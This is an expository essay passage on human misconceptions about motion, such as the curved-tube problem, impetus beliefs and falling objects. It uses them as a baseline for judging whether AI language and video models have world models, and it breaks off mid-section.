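# Human physical misconceptions as a baseline for judging world models in AI

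## What does a physics mistake tell us about a model's picture of the world?

Naive physics, also called intuitive physics, is the set of beliefs about how objects behave that people hold without physics teaching or in spite of it. Psychologists have studied it for more than forty years, often with short problems about balls, strings and falling weights that need no calculation. Adults get many of these problems wrong, and their errors follow patterns. AI researchers now give similar problems to language models and video models, which also make errors. Many readers conclude from these errors that the systems have no internal model of the world, though few people would conclude the same about the adults.

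The example throughout is a problem that McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave to students in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*. A C-shaped tube lies flat on a table. Someone shoots a ball into one end, and it comes out of the other. Seen from above, what path does the ball take after it leaves the tube? McLaren, Wood and McLaren (2013), in *Naïve Physics*, restate the problem without friction or air resistance, and point out that the view from above lets us ignore gravity too. The ball travels in a straight line, in the direction it was moving at the instant it left the tube.

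### Why the path is straight

The answer follows from inertia, the tendency of a body to keep its velocity, meaning both its speed and its direction, unless a net force acts on it. On the table, gravity pulls the ball down and the table pushes it up with equal force, so they cancel and only horizontal forces can change the ball's velocity.

An object accelerates whenever its velocity changes, including when it changes direction at constant speed. Newton's second law relates acceleration to force by *F* = *ma*, where *m* is the object's mass. A ball that moves at speed *v* round a bend of radius *r* accelerates towards the centre of the bend at *v*²/*r*. If the ball has a mass of 50 grams and moves at 1 metre per second round a bend of radius 25 centimetres, it accelerates at 4 metres per second squared, so the tube wall must push it inward with a force of 0.2 newtons.

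The wall ends at the mouth of the tube, so the horizontal force on the ball drops to zero, and so does its acceleration. The ball's position *t* seconds later is its position at the exit plus *t* times its exit velocity. This formula doesn't include the earlier bend, so a ball that reached the same point at the same velocity through a straight tube would follow the same path. On a real table friction would also act, but it pushes backwards along the line of travel, so it slows the ball without turning it.

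Many people draw a curve instead. In the 1980 study, a third of the 47 students did so for the C-shaped tube, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*. Some explain that the ball has picked up a curving tendency inside the tube, which continues outside and slowly fades. This is an example of the impetus belief, that a moving object carries an internal force that keeps it going and gradually runs out.

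The belief is understandable. *Poincaré, inertia, and a common misconception* quotes the French mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré, who asked how the Greeks could have missed the principle of inertia if the mind could not help accepting it. Everyday objects do stop when people stop pushing them, because of friction, which is easy to overlook.

### World models, and the systems that may have them

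A world model is internal structure that represents states of the world, and sometimes how they change, and that a system uses to produce its answers. For the tube problem, this structure might represent where the ball is, which way it is moving and whether anything is pushing it, and the system's answer would have to depend on it. A world model doesn't have to be correct, so one that includes a fading "impetus" still counts.

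Researchers do not all use the term this way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) notes that it has no unified definition and cites an influential 2018 usage by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a world model is an entire network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025), Li, Viégas and Wattenberg instead look for a world model inside the network. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose movements follow from a simplified floor plan of the living room, contained in its control network and marked with the robot's position. They also give a formal definition, which matters later for distinguishing a poor world model from the lack of one.

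A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences. Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game, so on their approach, perfect answers do not establish that a program has a world model.

The dispute is mostly about two kinds of system, language models and vision-language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train on a very large amount of text to assign probabilities to the next word or word fragment. It writes an answer by choosing one word or fragment at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. Vision-language models also accept images, so a researcher could give them the tube problem as a diagram.

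Some video models generate clips, and one could give such a model the first second of the ball's run and see where the ball goes next. Others, called encoders, turn a clip into internal numbers that researchers can study. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines two encoders. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own internal description of hidden or future parts of a clip, while VideoMAE-v2 learns by filling in missing pixels.

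To examine such a network's internal activity, researchers train a probe, a simple function that estimates a quantity such as velocity from that activity. For the tube, they would record the activity while the network processes clips of rolling balls, fit the probe to each ball's known direction, and test it on new clips. Joseph and colleagues used probes to estimate speed, direction and acceleration.

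A probe's success shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. It does not show whether the network uses that information, so, as Li and colleagues explain, researchers often alter the internal activity and check whether the output changes too. The probe also has to be simple, because a complicated enough probe could compute the ball's direction itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network.

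### What a system can do and what it does on a test

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence from performance, a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes it as the difference between what a system knows and what it does. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, as if the floating surprised them. They may drop the toys only because their motor control is poor. Other failures do come from a lack of knowledge, as when someone who speaks only English cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin.

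*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids disputes over what it means for a language model to "know" something by defining performance and competence in terms that apply to both people and machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour on a task matches some standard of success. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic.

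Language models offer a natural way to distinguish competence from performance. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that competence corresponds to the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance to its behaviour when prompted. On the tube problem, a researcher could ask the model for the path or compare the probabilities it assigns to "the ball rolls on in a straight line" and "the ball keeps curving", and the two methods may give different answers.

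### The argument from inconsistency to absence

The disputed inference can now be written out.

1. A system with a world model of moving objects would answer questions about moving objects consistently.
2. This system does not answer them consistently.
3. So this system has no world model of moving objects.

The form is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

"Consistently" can mean several things here. A system might answer the tube question differently on different days. It might predict a straight path for a ball and a curved one for water from a coiled hose, though the same law governs both. A single answer might also contradict itself, for example by giving an object a net force to the right and an acceleration to the left. That last example comes from *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026), a test that requires vision-language models to give the physical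 situation, the change and the result along with the answer.

Published conclusions are often weaker than line 3. Bourigault writes that a model which picks the right option while asserting an impossible change "has not demonstrated a reliable physical world model", and does not claim that the stated steps reveal the model's internal computation. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) connects fluent but ungrounded handling of equations with "the absence of a coherent internal model of the physical setup". The claim in line 3 is that a system has no world model, which is stronger than saying that it has no coherent one or has not shown a reliable one. The weaker claims are easily mistaken for the stronger one because all three start from the same wrong answers.

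Adults are a problem for the first premise, which covers any system with a world model, because people are the standard example of such a system. They can walk over rough ground and stack dishes precariously on a drying rack, yet their answers to questions about motion are inconsistent. Smith, Battaglia and Vul found in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* that the same people who drew the wrong path for a ball cut loose from a pendulum could place a bucket to catch it roughly where correct physics predicts. In the tube problem, accuracy rose when people had to catch a real ball as it emerged, according to *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*. If inconsistent answers were enough to show that a system has no world model, these adults would have none.

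A defender of the argument could reply in at least three ways. They could accept the result and hold that people have no world model of moving balls, only habits that work. They could narrow the premise to answers of one kind, so that a conflict between drawing and catching no longer counts as inconsistency. Or they could hold that models are inconsistent in a way, or to a degree, that people are not, which makes the question one of measurement rather than logic. All three replies need evidence about what produces the answers, in people as well as in machines.

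### Five things that could lie behind the same mistake

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that a single test result cannot prove that a capacity is present or absent. A failure leaves several candidate explanations. The table lists five, each with an invented pattern of answers to the tube problem and closely related problems.

| What may be inside the system | What that means | Example of its answers |
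|---|---|---|
| No world model | The system matches each question to similar cases in its past, and nothing in it stands for the ball's motion. | A straight line for the textbook wording, a curve when the ball becomes a "marble" and the tube a "pipe", and a straight line again when someone mirrors the diagram. |
| A fragmented world model | The system has several partial models that do not fit together, and it uses each one consistently in its own range of situations. | A curve for every ball from every tube and a straight line for water from every hose, whatever the wording. |
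| A coherent but wrong world model | A single model covers all the cases and contains a false rule. | A curve for balls, marbles and water alike, which always straightens with distance as the supposed impetus fades. |
| A correct world model, masked by the test | The system has the right model, but some feature of the test keeps it from showing in the answer. | A curve in a one-word reply, and a straight line when the system has room to write out its working. |
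| A mixture of many people's models | The system has absorbed the beliefs of many writers, and each answer draws on one of them. | Out of a hundred identical questions, sixty straight lines and forty curves, each with an explanation that fits its own answer. |

The first candidate explanation has also been proposed for people. McLaren and colleagues argue that people mostly answer such problems by recalling similar-looking events, and only afterwards build a physical explanation, such as one based on impetus.

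Language models may also work from a coherent but wrong physical model. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* describes cases of "modeling drift", in which a language model sets up the wrong physical situation at the start and then reasons coherently from it to a wrong answer.

Millière and Rathkopf distinguish masking by extra task demands, by limits on how much computation a model may do before it answers, and by interference from a second mechanism inside the network. The C-shaped tube problem could involve any of these. A vision-language model might misread which end of the tube is the exit, which is an error about the picture and not about motion. A language model that has to reply in one word has no chance to work through the forces. A network that contains a sound general rule might also contain a memorised link between curved tubes and curved paths that overrides the rule.

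A language model trains on text by textbook authors, puzzled pupils and novelists, who do not all understand physics in the same way. No single person's beliefs closely match this mixture. Inconsistency across a hundred of the model's answers could therefore reflect disagreement among the writers, even if each writer was consistent.

A single curved line drawn on a diagram is consistent with every explanation in the table. A second answer helps only if the explanations predict different answers, and sometimes they don't. Someone who draws a curve but puts a cup in the right place to catch the ball might have two separate models, one for drawing and one for acting, or a single correct model that the drawing task obscures. Smith and colleagues favour separate systems of knowledge for different tasks, but they needed a second experiment, in which people saw the pendulum move before they drew,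 to check whether the still diagram had been the obstacle.

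## What mistakes do adults make about moving objects?

The C-shaped tube was one of several drawing problems in the 1980 study. In each diagram, a tube or string made a ball move along a curve and then released it, and the students drew the path they thought the ball would take next. The correct path was always a straight line. A third of the students drew a curve for the C-shaped tube. The Christian Science Monitor reports that 51% did so for a spiral tube and 30% for a ball whirled on a string.

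The ball should move in a straight line after leaving either the spiral or the C. Yet the two percentages imply that at least 18% of the students drew a curve for the spiral and something else for the C. The answers were still somewhat consistent, since students who drew a curve for the spiral tended to draw one for the string as well (Dye, 2013, *Curvilinear Impetus Bias*).

Of the 47 students, 22 had completed a high school physics course and 10 had completed at least one in college. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green found striking misconceptions in over half of the group, including many students who had taken physics.

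### The impetus theory

In interviews, some of the students used the word "momentum" for the fading tendency to curve that they believed the ball had. In physics, momentum is mass times velocity. It points in the direction of travel and changes only when a force acts, so it can't keep the ball curving or fade by itself.

McCloskey (1983), in *Naive Theories of Motion*, argued that this idea belongs to a well-developed theory that people acquire from experience. He had 13 people think aloud while they solved motion problems, then interviewed them at length about their answers, and concluded that 11 held the same theory. Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, set out the theory's two claims: setting an object in motion gives it an impetus, and the impetus then fades, either by itself or because of outside influences.

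To predict a curved path after the tube, impetus theory must also assume that an object forced round a bend picks up a curved impetus. McCloskey, Caramazza and Green called this the "curvilinear impetus principle", according to *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics* (Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues, 2021). The theory then predicts a path that bends most just outside the tube and straightens as the impetus runs out.

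Medieval scholars held a similar view. *Investigations about Science Misconceptions* (2010) names Ibn Sina and Abu'l-Barakat among those who taught that a force keeps a body in steady motion, and impetus theories remained current in Europe until Newton. Medieval scholars wrote their theory down and defended it, whereas McCloskey had to piece his subjects' theory together from what they said about particular problems.

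That leaves room for doubt about the 11 out of 13. Cooke and Breedin object that the case for a general theory rested largely on those 13 people's verbal reports and on isolated problems. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, point out that many of McCloskey's subjects appealed to impetus when he asked them, apparently neutrally, to explain their answers. Such an interview might uncover a belief that a drawing does not show, but it might also prompt people to make up a reason on the spot. In other researchers' interviews, by contrast, most students arrived at adequate justifications after long discussions. Donley and Ashcraft suspect that those discussions had taught the students something, or that the students were just going along with the interviewer. Psychologists still disagree about whether beliefs like these count as a theory.

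### The coin toss

The physics education researcher John Clement looked for the same belief by asking about forces instead of paths. In a 1982 study, he showed university students a tossed coin on its way up, halfway between the hand and the highest point, and asked them to draw an arrow for each force on it. If we ignore air resistance, the only force is gravity, which pulls down. Many students also drew an arrow pointing up. Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, report that Clement found this in 75% of students who had already been taught the relevant mechanics. In interviews, students called the extra arrow "the force of the throw" or the "upward original force".

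*Connecting Three Pivotal Concepts in K-12 Science State Standards* (2016) reports that students explain the rest of the coin's flight similarly. They think the force of the hand must be greater than gravity while the coin rises. In their view, this force gradually fades, so it equals gravity at the highest point and is weaker than gravity on the way down.

This account is wrong at every stage. A 5-gram coin weighs about 0.05 newtons, and that is the net force on it from the moment it leaves the hand until someone catches it. The mistake is easiest to see at the highest point, where the coin is momentarily at rest. If the forces on it balanced there, it would hang in the air.

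The students treat net force as if it must point the way the object is moving. In Newton's second law, net force points in the direction of the change in velocity, which is downward for a rising coin. The same confusion appears in a question about a lift that a cable raises at constant speed. The lift's velocity isn't changing, so the cable pulls up as hard as gravity pulls down. Many students say the cable must pull harder because the lift is going up.

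Clement's wording may have inflated his figure. He asked for "one or more arrows" and told students to draw longer arrows for larger forces. Donley and Ashcraft criticise this as a leading question, because the correct answer is a single force. The instruction about length may have suggested to students that they should draw more than one arrow.

### Objects that fall from a moving carrier

Suppose a plane flies level at 100 metres per second and releases a bomb from 500 metres up. Without air resistance, the bomb keeps its forward speed while it falls, so it follows a parabola. The fall takes √(2*h*/*g*), or about 10 seconds, where *h* is the height and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. The bomb therefore lands about a kilometre ahead of the point of release.

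In McCloskey's research, 36% of people said that a bomb dropped from a moving plane would fall straight down. Psychologists call this the straight-down belief. It seems to conflict with the belief that moving objects acquire impetus, because a bomb that has been moving at 100 metres per second should have plenty. McCloskey proposed that people distinguish objects that move from objects that are carried. In his account, people think a carried object never acquires forward impetus, so it can only drop when released.

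Donley and Ashcraft's data on undergraduates who had just started a basic physics course fit this distinction. About 65% drew the right path for a ball that goes over a cliff edge under its own motion, but only about 15% did for the bomb. At least about half the students therefore got the ball right and the bomb wrong, although the two cases are the same under Newton's laws. Their answers were inconsistent by the standard of Newtonian physics, but may have been consistent by their own if they thought that being carried is different from moving.

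Some wrong answers fit this pattern less well. Between 21% and 26% of each student group drew the bomb falling forward along a straight diagonal, rather than along a parabola or straight down. On the cliff problem, 11% of the basic students had the ball go straight out and then straight down.

What people see may also lead them to believe that an object dropped from a moving plane falls straight down. Viewed from the plane, a bomb does fall straight down, because both keep the same forward speed. McCloskey and two colleagues attributed the belief at least partly to a perceptual illusion.

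### Children and the U-shaped curve

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked college students and children aged 4 to 12 to draw the path of a ball as it leaves a curved tube. Preschool and kindergarten children did as well as the college students, and school-aged children did worse than both. Accuracy therefore followed a U-shaped curve with age, rather than the steady improvement one might expect if people learn about motion from experience.

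The youngest children could have been right for reasons unrelated to how they think objects move. A four-year-old may draw a straight line because straight lines are easier to draw, or may tend to give that sort of answer whatever the question. Kaiser and colleagues tested both explanations in a second study, and the results suggested that neither accounted for the correct answers.

They interpret the dip as a sign that school-aged children are developing theories of motion that include some false principles. They compare it to the "growth errors" that psychologists find in other areas, where children start to make a mistake they did not make when younger. If they are right, a child with a general but false idea about curved motion scores worse on the tube problem than a younger child with no such idea. Accuracy would then be a poor guide to how much of a world model a child has.

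The U-shape doesn't hold for every problem. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) asked children where a ball would land if it rolled off a table or fell from a moving model train. The youngest children generally got both problems wrong because they expected the ball to fall straight down. The age differences may also depend partly on how researchers ask. Cooke and Breedin mention preliminary work in which these differences disappeared when people judged whether a simulated path looked plausible instead of predicting one.

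### What physics courses change

The early studies gave physics teaching a reputation for not changing these beliefs. Donley and Ashcraft thought the evidence for this was weak. Some studies tested people only after a course, so they showed that errors remained but not whether people had made more before it. Others compared people who had taken physics with people who had not, but people who choose physics may already differ from those who don't.

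They therefore tested comparable groups before and after the lectures on motion at Cleveland State University. The "after" groups had not seen the problems, so practice could not have helped them. The table gives the percentage who drew the correct path. In the softball problem, as in the spiral, people who get it wrong typically continue a curve. In the pendulum problem, the ball comes loose at the bottom of its swing.

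| Problem | Basic course, before | Basic course, after | Advanced course, before | Advanced course, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral tube | 54 | 84.5 | 55 | 74 |
| Softball | 39.5 | 66.5 | 64 | 74 |
| Bomb | 14.5 | 27.5 | 42 | 43 |
| Cliff | 64.5 | 68.5 | 65 | 78 |
| Pendulum | 11 | 20.5 | 23 | 62 |

In the basic course, only the gains on the spiral and softball problems were statistically significant. The share of students who drew a curve for the spiral fell from 24% to 6%. The share who gave the straight-down answer to the bomb problem fell only from 43% to 36%. In the advanced course, only the pendulum gain was significant. The groups were small, between 23 and 51 students each, so some of the other gains may be real too.

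Donley and Ashcraft suggest that the curved paths are easier to correct because a student needs only one principle, inertia. For a falling object, the student also has to combine a steady forward motion with an accelerating downward one.

The two "before" columns support the concern that students who choose physics already differ from those who don't. Before the relevant lectures, 42% of the advanced students answered the bomb problem correctly, compared with 14.5% of the basic students. If researchers compared these groups only after their courses, they could easily credit the lectures with a difference that was already there. Comparisons between the trained and untrained students in the 1980 study call for the same caution, especially because the college-trained group had only ten students.

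Even long training in physics doesn't guarantee a perfect score. Donley and Ashcraft also tested seven physics faculty members, and one got the spiral problem wrong. All eight psychologists they tested got it right, but only two solved the bomb problem.

### How the question changes the answer

People can make fewer errors when a problem is familiar. In a 1986 study by Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander, which Cooke and Breedin describe, people did better when the spiral tube became a coiled garden hose with water running through it. The proposed explanation is that people look for a memory that matches the problem, and most have seen water leave a hose. Because most haven't seen a ball leave a spiral tube, they solve that problem using general ideas about physics, which may be false.

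The impetus theory could still explain the unfamiliar cases. But the hose result shows that a person can predict a straight path for water and a curved one for a ball without noticing a conflict.

The drawing affects people's answers, as does the story. In *Investigations about Science Misconceptions*, people gave more curved paths for a tube with three half-turns than for a tube with one, as they had for the spiral in 1980. Cooke and Breedin suspected that people sometimes continue the curve because it completes the drawing nicely. They gave 60 people, from Rice University and from NASA and one of its contractors, four problems in three versions each. One version of the tube had a straight piece added at the start, and another turned the drawing so that the exit pointed down the page. Some people drew the path and others picked it from four options. Some saw a moving display and others a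 still one.

None of these changes affects the forces on the ball, so a person who works from a general theory, true or false, should give the same answer each time. But the paths people chose and the reasons they gave varied with the response method and with features of the display. Cooke and Breedin concluded that people work out their answers on the spot, using cues in the problem and knowledge that is not always naive.

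*Are Conceptions Of Motion Based On A Naive Theory Or On Prototypes?* offers a possible mechanism. In its interviews, people solving motion problems said they acted out the situation in their minds and did not feel they were deducing the answer from a theory. Changes in how the problem portrayed the situation changed what they imagined. These reports are limited evidence of what produces the answers, but the mechanism would explain why an extra piece of tube could matter.

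Moving displays help adults judge motion but do not eliminate their errors. Cooke and Breedin cite work in which such displays improved performance on unfamiliar problems. Dye describes another study in which college students watched six animated paths for a ball leaving a tube or a broken string, and a third of them still chose a path that fits a naive view of motion.

### Replications

The spiral-tube error has turned up again in newer samples, including one that Dye and colleagues tested at Arizona State University. They also asked students how a person running along a spiral chalked on the ground would move after leaving it. The students expected people and balls to curve to the same degree. When the researchers had people run out of such a spiral, the runners did curve on average, so the students were wrong only about balls. Physics teachers knew that the ball goes straight but wrongly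 expected the runner to do the same. Dye infers that both groups applied one rule to both kinds of motion, which would mean that the students misapplied a correct observation about people to balls.

It is less certain how common the errors are. Robertson and colleagues gave slightly modified versions of three older problems to students in introductory physics courses at six US universities, after the students had been taught about forces. They gave the coin toss to 644 students, the curved tubes to 214, and a question about the forces on a swinging pendulum to 429. Their scoring favoured finding impetus. They counted every curved path and every upward arrow on the coin, along with any drawing that either of two coders judged impetus-like.

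Robertson and colleagues still found fewer such drawings than the original studies did on all three problems. For the pendulum, an earlier study had reported that 63% of students drew a horizontal force in the direction of motion. Robertson and colleagues' total was 14.5%, even though it included horizontal arrows in both directions. It ranged from 4.5% at one university to 36.8% in a course at another.

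About three quarters of the students who drew arrows that looked like impetus labelled them in a way that fits the belief, so the belief reported in older studies was probably not just a result of misreading arrows that stood for velocity. Fewer students may now hold the belief when they start their courses, or the courses may deal with it better, since all those in the sample drew on research into how students learn physics. The early papers may also have generalised too far from small groups, although Robertson and colleagues think this somewhat unlikely because so many teachers recognise the error. Their sample probably included too many wealthy students to represent the country, and they had no pre-course test that could distinguish between these explanations.

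## How do people act well with wrong beliefs about motion?

Most of the errors in the previous section came from people who drew a path, picked one from a page or explained a force. People seldom do any of that in daily life. They watch things move, catch them, throw them and stop them falling over. People often, but not always, do better when psychologists test them on practical tasks like these, and psychologists disagree about why.

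### Watching the ball leave the tube

Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, asked people to pick the correct path for a ball leaving a curved tube. Some saw the ball move along the paths, and others saw still versions. Adults chose correctly more often when they saw the motion.

Women who saw the still versions chose a curved path more often than any other path, and some women chose one even when they saw the ball move. Men did better in both conditions, and differences in physics teaching did not explain the gap. Telling adults to imagine the event did not help them with the still versions. Imagination may help in other cases, since Smith and colleagues cite a later study in which people judged a pendulum's motion more accurately after imagining it swinging.

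Recognising a wrong path may be easier than predicting the right one. Someone who sees a ball swerve with nothing touching it may notice that it looks odd, even if they could not have predicted its path.

Seeing motion does not always help. McCloskey and Kohl (1983) showed one group a still diagram, another a ball that circled, and a third a ball that circled and then flew off. According to *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, the paths the three groups predicted did not differ significantly. Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) found in *Influence of Animation on Dynamical Judgments* that animation stopped helping when more than one property of an object affected its motion. To judge a ball leaving a tube, a viewer only has to follow its position, but a spinning wheel's motion also depends on how its mass is distributed.

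Some errors appear in perception. Many people believe that a ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the thrower's hand, and they make the same mistake when they watch animations of low throws. People who see a moving object vanish also tend to remember it as slightly further along than it was. Freyd and Jones found in 1994 that this shift was larger when an object left a spiral tube along a curve than when it left in a straight line, as if the viewers had expected the curve. Smith and colleagues caution that such shifts may come from perceptual biases rather than beliefs about how objects move.

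### Catching and throwing

The clearest test of action on the tube problem used a real spiral of transparent tubing. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, about 70 students each did one of three tasks. Some drew the path on paper, and 62.5% of them got it wrong. Others looked at the real tube and chose from six printed paths, and they did worst. The last group reached out to catch a metal ball as it emerged, and they did best.

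The scoring makes the catchers' advantage hard to measure. Any curve counted as an error in the drawing and choosing tasks, but in the catching task a hand counted as correct if the index knuckle was within an inch of the ball's true path. The spiral was 44 centimetres across, so a ball that kept following its curve would still be within an inch of the straight path 10 centimetres beyond the exit. So a student who expected a curve could still have scored as correct by reaching for the ball close to the tube.

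Krist, Fieberg and Wilkening reported in 1993 that children as young as five also could propel an object correctly and then wrongly explain what had guided their action.

If someone drops a ball from one metre above your hand, after 0.3 seconds it has fallen 44 centimetres and is moving at 2.9 metres per second. If you assumed it would keep that speed, you would expect it to reach your hand in another 0.19 seconds. Because gravity keeps accelerating it, it arrives in 0.15 seconds. Your hand would close about 0.04 seconds late, when the ball was already about 17 centimetres below it.

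Zago, Lacquaniti and their colleagues found that people's timing depends on the task. Smith and colleagues report that when people pressed a button as a falling ball passed a marker, they seemed to ignore its acceleration. Zago and Lacquaniti argue that people anticipate gravity when they catch the ball at the same point, and that they use different systems for the two tasks. Catchers also tense their muscles more for a heavier ball, yet the same people answer incorrectly when asked which of two balls would land first.

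Catching a ball doesn't always require predicting where it will land. A baseball outfielder could work out the landing point from the ball's speed and angle and run there, or could simply run so that the ball always appears to move in a straight line at a constant speed, which also leads to the ball. This second method would explain why outfielders usually run along curves and why, in virtual reality, they can catch balls whose paths break the laws of physics.

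In the first section's terms, the outfielder's rule is a habit that works. Using it requires continuous information about where the ball is, but not internal structure that represents how the ball will move next. To show that people have such structure, researchers need tasks that people cannot do just by tracking the object.

### Mistakes in action

McCloskey and Kohl also asked people to push a puck through a slightly curved, C-shaped course. A straight push could get the puck through, but 25% of the people pushed it in a way that suggested they expected it to curve. The error can therefore affect people's actions.

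People's stated beliefs may influence how they launch a puck because they have to plan the launch before the puck moves, whereas a catcher can respond to the ball as it moves. This explanation fits both results, but the puck experiment did not test it.

Experience with objects does not guarantee correct predictions about them either. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, quote the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver, who once went to fetch weight belts for herself and two friends from a boat. Her own belt was adjusted to make her just buoyant. She put it on, took another in each hand, slipped into the water and sank to the bottom of the harbour. She had carried such belts for years and understood at once what had gone wrong, but had not used that knowledge when she planned the swim.

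### Impetus as a rule of thumb

Kozhevnikov and Hegarty proposed in 2001 that the impetus belief serves as a default heuristic, a rule of thumb that gives a quick answer from little information. On this view, people hold the belief despite its errors because it is usually good enough.

Suppose you push a book across a table and let go when it is moving at 1 metre per second. If the coefficient of friction, *μ*, is 0.3, the book slides a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), or about 17 centimetres, before it stops. At 2 metres per second it slides about 68 centimetres. To derive these distances, you need to know how friction slows the book. Someone who thinks the push gave the book an impetus that runs out can't calculate them, but can predict that the book will stop and that a harder push will send it further.

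The rule fails when friction is negligible or when the object has been moving along a curve. People may keep using it because such cases are rare or because the mistakes are harmless. For example, few people are harmed by misjudging where a ball will go when it leaves a spiral tube.

This explains how a false belief can survive in someone who gets by well, but it doesn't show that the belief guides their actions. On an ordinary table, someone who reasons with impetus and someone who correctly accounts for friction would both expect the book to stop, so only unusual cases can distinguish them. Even if the belief guides action, it could still be part of a world model, since a world model doesn't have to be correct.

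### Simulation in the head

A different explanation is that people have a fairly accurate model of physics that they can use but can't put into words. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) compares this model to a physics engine, the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. A physics engine starts with the objects' positions and velocities, applies simple rules to work out where they will be a moment later, and repeats. A person might be able to run a similar simulation without being able to state Newton's laws.

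For a question such as "Will this tower of blocks fall?", their account has three steps.

1. The person forms an estimate of the scene. It is noisy, because vision does not give the exact position of every block, and it allows for a small unseen disturbance such as a bump.
2. The person draws a possible version of the scene from that estimate and simulates what happens to it, using approximate physics. They may do this several times, with slightly different starting positions.
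3. The person averages the outcomes. If most of the blocks fall in most of the simulations, the tower looks unstable.

A simplified case shows why the noise matters. Suppose a block 10 centimetres wide sticks out over the edge of a table, and the observer's estimate of its position has a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. The block stays up as long as its centre of mass is above the table. If the centre is 4 centimetres inside the edge, the block falls in only about 2% of simulations. If it is half a centimetre inside, the block falls in about 40%. Under exact physics, the block stays up in both cases, but it looks much less safe in the second.

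Battaglia and colleagues tested the account by having 13 people rate how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. Each person rated every tower six times. The researchers also ran a computer version of the three steps and used the average proportion of blocks that fell as its prediction. These predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simulation with exact positions and no disturbance had a correlation of only 0.64.

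The noisy simulation also correctly predicted that people would misjudge one tower, rating it among the least stable. The tower would stand, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any small change would bring it down. People were right about whether a tower would fall only 66% of the time, so the evidence for the account is its match to their judgements rather than their accuracy.

The researchers chose the amounts of noise and disturbance that fit best, though nearby values also worked well. The chosen uncertainty in position was 20% of a block's shorter side, and the disturbance was about as strong as a light tap. Feedback after each tower does not seem to explain the result, because ten new people who got no feedback gave very similar ratings.

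### Objections to the simulation account

Davis and Marcus accept that people sometimes simulate, but they think simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics. One of their objections is that people make large, systematic errors on problems that involve the same physics as the towers. For example, a 2-kilogram weight 30 centimetres from the pivot of a balance beam balances a 3-kilogram weight 20 centimetres from the pivot on the other side, because weight times distance is the same on both sides. People who haven't learned this rule make predictable mistakes about such beams. Yet a balance beam can be built out of blocks, and the procedure that generated the random towers would occasionally produce one.

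Noise in perception may explain people's mistakes about which of two colliding objects is heavier, but Davis and Marcus argue that it can't explain their mistakes about balance beams. People's reactions to gyroscopes are even harder to explain this way. People can hardly believe how a gyroscope behaves even while they experience it, yet the physics engine that Battaglia and colleagues used can simulate one.

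Other problems are easy for people but hard to simulate. If you put some objects in a box, close the lid and shake it, you know they are still inside. A simulation would have to follow every collision, and would become more complicated with each object you added. It is much simpler to apply the rule that things in a closed container stay there. Davis and Marcus make the same point with an eel in a closed fish tank. You know it will stay there even if you have no idea how eels swim.

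Response times give more direct evidence for such rules. In one experiment that Davis and Marcus describe, people watched a ball bounce around a table and predicted whether it would hit a red or a green target first. A noisy simulation matched most of their answers. But in some layouts the ball had to reach one target before the other, whatever route it took. People then answered correctly much earlier than the simulation predicted, apparently because they had noticed that the route didn't matter.

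People can also get different answers from mental simulation than from other kinds of reasoning. Suppose two glasses, one narrow and one wide, are the same height and filled with water to the same level. Which has to tilt further before the water pours out? In a 1999 study by Daniel Schwartz, 19 out of 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better.

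The narrow glass has to tilt further before it pours. When a glass of width *w* tilts by an angle *θ*, the water on the lower side rises towards the rim by (*w*/2) tan *θ*, measured along the glass. If the water starts 2 centimetres below the rim, a glass 4 centimetres wide pours at 45 degrees and one 8 centimetres wide at about 27 degrees. The people who visualised the glasses presumably did not derive this formula, so the result supports the idea that imagining motion can give people knowledge they don't otherwise use.

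Davis and Marcus also point out that people may not be simulating even when their answers closely match a simulation's. Someone could predict where a ball lands by stepping through its flight or by using a formula for the whole path, and get the same answer. Researchers would need other evidence, such as response times, to tell these methods apart. Davis and Marcus also argue that the simulation account makes no general predictions until someone can say which problems people solve by simulation.

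### The same pendulum in three tasks

Smith and colleagues tested whether the task makes the difference. They analysed 32 students' answers about the path of a pendulum's ball after the cord is cut. In the catching task, students watched the pendulum swing on a screen and moved a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still and they chose when to cut the cord. Afterwards they drew the ball's path on four still diagrams.

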